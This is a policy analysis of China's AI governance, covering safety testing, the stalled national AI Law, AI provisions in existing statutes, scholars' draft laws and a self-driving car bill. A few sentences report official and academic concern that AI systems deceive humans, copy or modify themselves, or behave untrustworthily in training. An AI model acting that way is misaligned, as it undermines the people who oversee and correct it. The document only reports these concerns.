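Critics of the Chinese system argue that it measures control over political and unlawful content far more than danger. The 2024 test document supports this criticism. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of personal rights, and unreliable output in specialised services. The first group includes inciting the overthrow of the state and harming the country's image. None of the pass marks covers a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or evade its operators' control.

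Yuan and colleagues provide further evidence, although they weren't making this argument. Their comparison lists attention to chemical, biological and nuclear risks under the 2023 American executive order, but not under China's generative AI rule of the same year.

A defender of the system could reply that TC260 did consider these risks. In its 2024 document, it tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The government's definition of *anquan* also includes content control, so the tests do measure part of what the 2025 target covered. The regulator can already demand test results before a launch, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities without building a new system.

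State research bodies had also taken up these risks by the deadline. In April 2025 an institute under the industry ministry listed loss of control among five ethical risks of AI in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025). In *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), the state telecommunications academy (中国信息通信研究院) treats present and "frontier" risks as intertwined and presents its own safety benchmark for large models. Leading Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments in 2025.

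But China's attention to AI risks does not show that it can assess them. *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), a report from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, warned a month before the deadline that highly autonomous AI had shown tendencies to deceive and self-replicate. It judged the world's existing assessment tools inadequate and found that voluntary initiatives had not produced enforceable safety limits. That criticism applies to every country, and the 2017 drafters could hardly have expected China to solve the problem alone. Still, it is hard to credit China with more than an initial capability, which is strong in assessing public content but weak in assessing dangerous abilities.

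Policy has moved further towards control since then, mostly through guidance and local drafts. In October 2026 Zhang, Zhang and Li wrote in *AI立法地方探路*, an article in the state magazine Liaowang, that untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents during training had made human control more urgent. The draft local regulations they describe address this mainly through duties to explain algorithms, which would not reveal whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. On 30 November the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for developers of intelligent robots. According to CCTV News, developers must ensure that people can pause or stop a robot, and that a robot that keeps learning behaves only in ways that humans can supervise.

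## National statutes and the AI Law that has not passed

The Chinese government put an AI Law on its public agenda in June 2023, but by early December 2026 it had not sent a bill to the legislature. Meanwhile, a few provisions on AI were added to existing statutes and State Council regulations. These provisions matter most under the middle reading of the 2025 target, which requires at least some AI rules to rank above departmental rules.

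### The AI Law in the planning documents

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish a yearly list of planned legislation, sorted by priority. The first tier of the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目* (2023) contains 17 bills that the government intended to submit that year, each with a named drafting body. The second tier contains 34 bills, including the AI Law, that the government was only preparing to submit, with no drafters named.

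Much of the press missed the distinction. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, expected a draft to be ready for lawmakers within the year and counted it among more than 50 planned measures, a total that includes both tiers. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) stated that the bill would go to the Standing Committee in 2023. The newspaper quoted Li Zonghui, an AI law specialist at a Nanjing university, who traced the idea of such a law to national planning in 2017, and it cited the 2025 target in support.

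The legislature had made no such commitment. Its five-year plan, translated by NPC Observer (2023), lists 130 projects for the term ending in 2028. They include laws on pharmacists, firearms and care for the elderly, but no AI law. The plan mentions AI only in a general clause that lets the Standing Committee take up unlisted bills for purposes such as AI's "healthy development". The Party's central leadership approves these plans, so the omission was probably deliberate. However, the plans are not binding, and the Standing Committee can add projects later.

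The table shows how the wording changed from year to year.

| Year | State Council | NPC Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Draft AI Law, second tier | No AI law in the five-year plan |
| 2024 | Draft AI Law, second tier | Research on legislation for AI's healthy development |
| 2025 | "Advance" legislative work for AI's healthy development; no bill named | Projects on AI's healthy development, preparatory tier |
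| 2026 | "Accelerate" comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development; no bill named | Projects on AI's healthy development, preparatory tier |

The State Council's 2025 legislative plan no longer mentioned the bill by name. It had a single sentence on AI, and its annex listed no AI law. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law had not moved up the list of priorities.

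Accounts conflict on whether the legislature's own 2025 plan included an AI law. The plan names no such bill. Its preparatory tier ends with a call for the relevant bodies to step up research and drafting on several subjects, including AI's healthy development, for review if circumstances allow. A few amendments to existing laws would satisfy that item, so it could only loosely be called a listing of an AI law. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) interpreted the legislature's promise of more research as a sign of caution, given industry's calls for growth and the rivalry with the United States.

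Some delegates to the full NPC have kept asking for the law. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao (2026) counted 268 bills from delegates in 2025 and named the AI Law among the recurring proposals on which the NPC's committees had reported nothing meaningful.

### What reached higher-ranking law by the deadline

Four provisions show how far AI had entered statutes and administrative regulations by the end of 2025.

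| Provision | Rank | In force from | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Art. 1019 | Statute | 1 January 2021 | Anyone who fakes another person's likeness |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 24 | Statute | 1 November 2021 | Organisations that make automated decisions with personal data |
| Network Data Security Management Regulations, Art. 19 | Administrative regulation | 1 January 2025 | Providers of generative AI |
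| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 20 | Statute | 1 January 2026 | The state |

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is the only one of the four that covers AI as a whole. The first draft of the amendment, in September, had no AI provision. An NPC committee proposed the article in response to suggestions from Standing Committee members, local authorities and the public, and the Standing Committee adopted it on 28 October 2025. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) includes the committee's report.

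Under Article 20, the state is to support research on AI and algorithms, promote training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. A second paragraph supports the use of AI for cybersecurity. The article places duties only on the state, not on companies, and none of the amendment's penalty clauses refers to it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* describes the new material as language about state support for AI. Several phrases in the article closely resemble the 2025 target, so the Standing Committee in effect wrote part of the policy goal into a statute without thereby achieving it.

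The article may still have a practical use. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer cited in Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), thinks it provides a legal foundation for future AI safety regulations. The CAC can now cite a statutory sentence on AI supervision as a basis for its rules. It is doubtful that such a general sentence can support new duties for companies. The article took effect on January 1, 2026, so at the end-of-2025 deadline it had been adopted but was not yet in force.

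The Personal Information Protection Law has much more force. Under Article 24, an organisation that uses personal data to make automated decisions must ensure that the decisions are transparent and fair, and may not charge people unreasonably different prices. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. For serious violations, a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover, far more than the 100,000 yuan maximum in the recommendation rule. Article 24 does not cover AI that makes no decisions about individuals, such as a program that controls a factory robot.

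Article 1019 of the Civil Code bans the use of information technology to forge a person's likeness, which covers deepfakes and gives the victim grounds to sue.

The network data regulations contain the clearest example of an AI duty in an administrative regulation. Article 19 requires providers of generative AI to strengthen the security of their training data and take effective steps against data risks. The article is binding and has the right legal rank, but it is one sentence long and adds little to the duties in the 2023 rule on generative AI. The State Council put the regulations in the first tier of its 2023 list and issued them in September 2024, which shows that it could move quickly on a digital bill it treated as a priority.

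### What a comprehensive law would add

The government has not published a draft of the AI Law, but scholars have written several, none of which has official standing. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the first well-known version, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Seven law schools wrote a separate draft in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024).

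The law schools' text, translated in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), would go beyond the existing rules in several ways:

- **Scope.** Article 2 covers the development, provision and use of AI in China, as well as activities abroad that may affect Chinese security, public interests or rights. It would therefore reach a laboratory's internal model, which the generative AI rule exempts.
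- **Training data.** Article 24 allows developers to train on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. They must mark the source conspicuously.
- **Decisions.** Article 35 gives organisations as well as individuals the right to an explanation, and lets them ask for a new decision with human participation.
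- **Liability.** Article 7 makes developers, providers and users each answerable for their own activities, and Article 26 encourages insurance against harm to third parties.

Under the principle in Article 7, courts would still have to decide how much each party owes when a developer's flawed model and a provider's careless use of it together cause an injury.

A considerable part of the draft aims to promote AI rather than restrain it. Its chapter on development and promotion has 18 articles, covering areas including computing power, public data, tax credits and government purchasing. A comprehensive law based on this draft would be as much an industrial policy as a safety law.

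The second version of the Academy's model law has the clearest licensing design. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) explains that developers would need a licence for activities on a "negative list" and only a registration for everything else. The existing system instead singles out services offered to the public that can influence opinion. A negative list could include a system that is dangerous for other reasons, even if the public never uses it.

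### The arguments for waiting and for a statute

Wang Hongyu, who heads the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, made the fullest official case for delay. In a speech at a Beijing conference in July 2024, summarised by Geopolitechs (2024), he argued that failing to develop AI would be the greatest insecurity, and that too much emphasis on safety could make China lose its competitive position. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which held back early motor vehicles by requiring a person to walk ahead of them.

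Wang proposed legislating in stages. Courts and legislators would first extend existing law by interpretation, for example on whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use. Local governments or the State Council would make rules for particular uses, such as connected cars. Short, narrow laws and amendments would address urgent problems, and a general law would cover only issues common to the whole field. Geopolitechs predicted that no AI Law would pass for at least two to three years, and none has passed so far.

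Much of what followed, including the amended Cybersecurity Law, fits this approach, so the delay looks more like a choice than a failure to finish a draft. The argument that the technology is changing too fast for a statute is also reasonable for technical duties. A statute drafted in early 2022 would probably have covered little about chatbots, and it would have been slower to revise than a CAC rule.

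That argument is much weaker for liability. The question of who must prove what went wrong does not depend on the latest model design, and departmental rules cannot settle it. Training data raises a similar problem, since developers and copyright owners both need to know whether training requires permission.

Both problems could be addressed without an AI Law. The Copyright Law allows an administrative regulation to add exceptions, and the State Council's 2026 plan includes preparatory work on that law's implementing regulations. The plan's second tier also includes a revision of the Product Quality Law, which could cover defective AI products. It is unclear whether either revision will address AI.

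The best argument for a single statute is that it could coordinate the many agencies that share responsibility for the existing rules and for ethics review. Amending a copyright or product law cannot establish which agency leads on AI or how the agencies' tests fit together. The State Council could assign some of this work by internal order, but a statute could also give the lead agency powers over companies.

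### Renewed activity in 2026

Officials spoke more about AI legislation in 2026, at first mainly about studying it. In March the Standing Committee promised to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Justice Minister He Rong promised to speed up such research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Xu Anbiao, a Standing Committee member, told the Chinese edition of the Global Times that AI legislation was a worldwide problem that required balancing regulation and support.

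In its May agenda, the State Council went further and promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation". But China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 bills for submission or the longer list of bills in preparation. The law's formal position was still weaker than in 2023, when it was listed in the second tier. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) also keeps AI in a general clause at the end of its preparatory tier, after 15 bills under continuing review and 19 due for a first reading.

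The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, has used the strongest language. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised faster progress on the AI Law, IT Home reported. On 3 November another official, Wang Ruomeng, said the commission would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to Caixin. The justice ministry, which reviews government bills before they go to the legislature, had been more guarded. At a May briefing reported by Huanqiu, Vice-Minister Wu Zeng still spoke of speeding up research on comprehensive legislation.

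No AI bill followed. NPC Observer's previews of the Standing Committee's April and June sessions do not feature one. Its *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) previewed ten bills for the August session, and Xinhua's account of that session describes none on AI. Caixin reported on 4 November, two days after the next session opened, that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. Even if the State Council submitted a bill in December, the usual three readings would probably delay its passage until at least spring 2027.

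### Local laws and self-driving cars

Cities and provinces have gone ahead without a national law. Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed AI regulations in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. In its 2025 plan, the State Council encouraged local governments to experiment with short, narrowly focused legislation, and Chongqing's city government promised that year to speed up its work on AI. Liaowang described a newer group of local drafts in October 2026. Local laws can test ideas on a small scale, but they apply only within their own area and cannot change the basic rules on compensation.

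The most substantial national step is a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee began reviewing on 25 August 2026. The revision and the AI Law were in the same tier of the State Council's list in 2023, but the revision moved up to the first tier in 2025. According to ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), self-driving cars complicate the revision because the current law assumes a human driver who holds a licence, obeys the rules and collects penalty points.

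People's Daily reported that the bill requires a self-driving car to pass a test of its compliance with traffic rules and be registered before it can use the roads. If the car breaks a traffic rule, its manufacturer or importer is responsible for the violation. The public security ministry will lead the drafting of procedures for handling these cases. Manufacturers and importers must also ensure the car's driving safety, cybersecurity and data security, and may not exaggerate what its self-driving functions can do. A separate provision bars internet platforms from using algorithms to push their workers into breaking traffic rules.

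The bill would give China national legislation on one of the few uses of AI that the 2017 plan named. But it came eight months after the deadline and had only reached its first reading. The provisions that People's Daily described determine who is responsible for a traffic violation, not who must compensate an injured pedestrian.

### Published verdicts on the target

There seems to be no official evaluation of the legal goal, and outside commentators have mostly judged the progress of the AI Law instead. Li Zonghui's 2023 comments are closest to the strict reading, because he treated a national AI law as part of the 2017 design. On that reading, Trivium China's finding in May 2025 that the law had no timeline suggested that the goal would be missed. Caixin's report on Article 20 fits the middle reading better, because it treats an AI clause in an existing statute as a real step in regulation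 and describes a shift away from a single law.

The most revealing official comment came in November 2026, when the planning official Wang Ruomeng said that the coming legislation would build the "four beams and eight pillars" of China's system of AI laws and regulations. The expression is a common Chinese one for a main structure. The phrase for the system, *falü fagui tixi* (法律法规体系), combines the terms in the 2025 target. If the main structure was still to be built in late 2026, it is hard to argue that officials considered the system established a year earlier. But the target was only to "initially establish" it, and Wang also spoke of drawing on China's existing experience of governing AI, so it could be argued that the foundations were already there.
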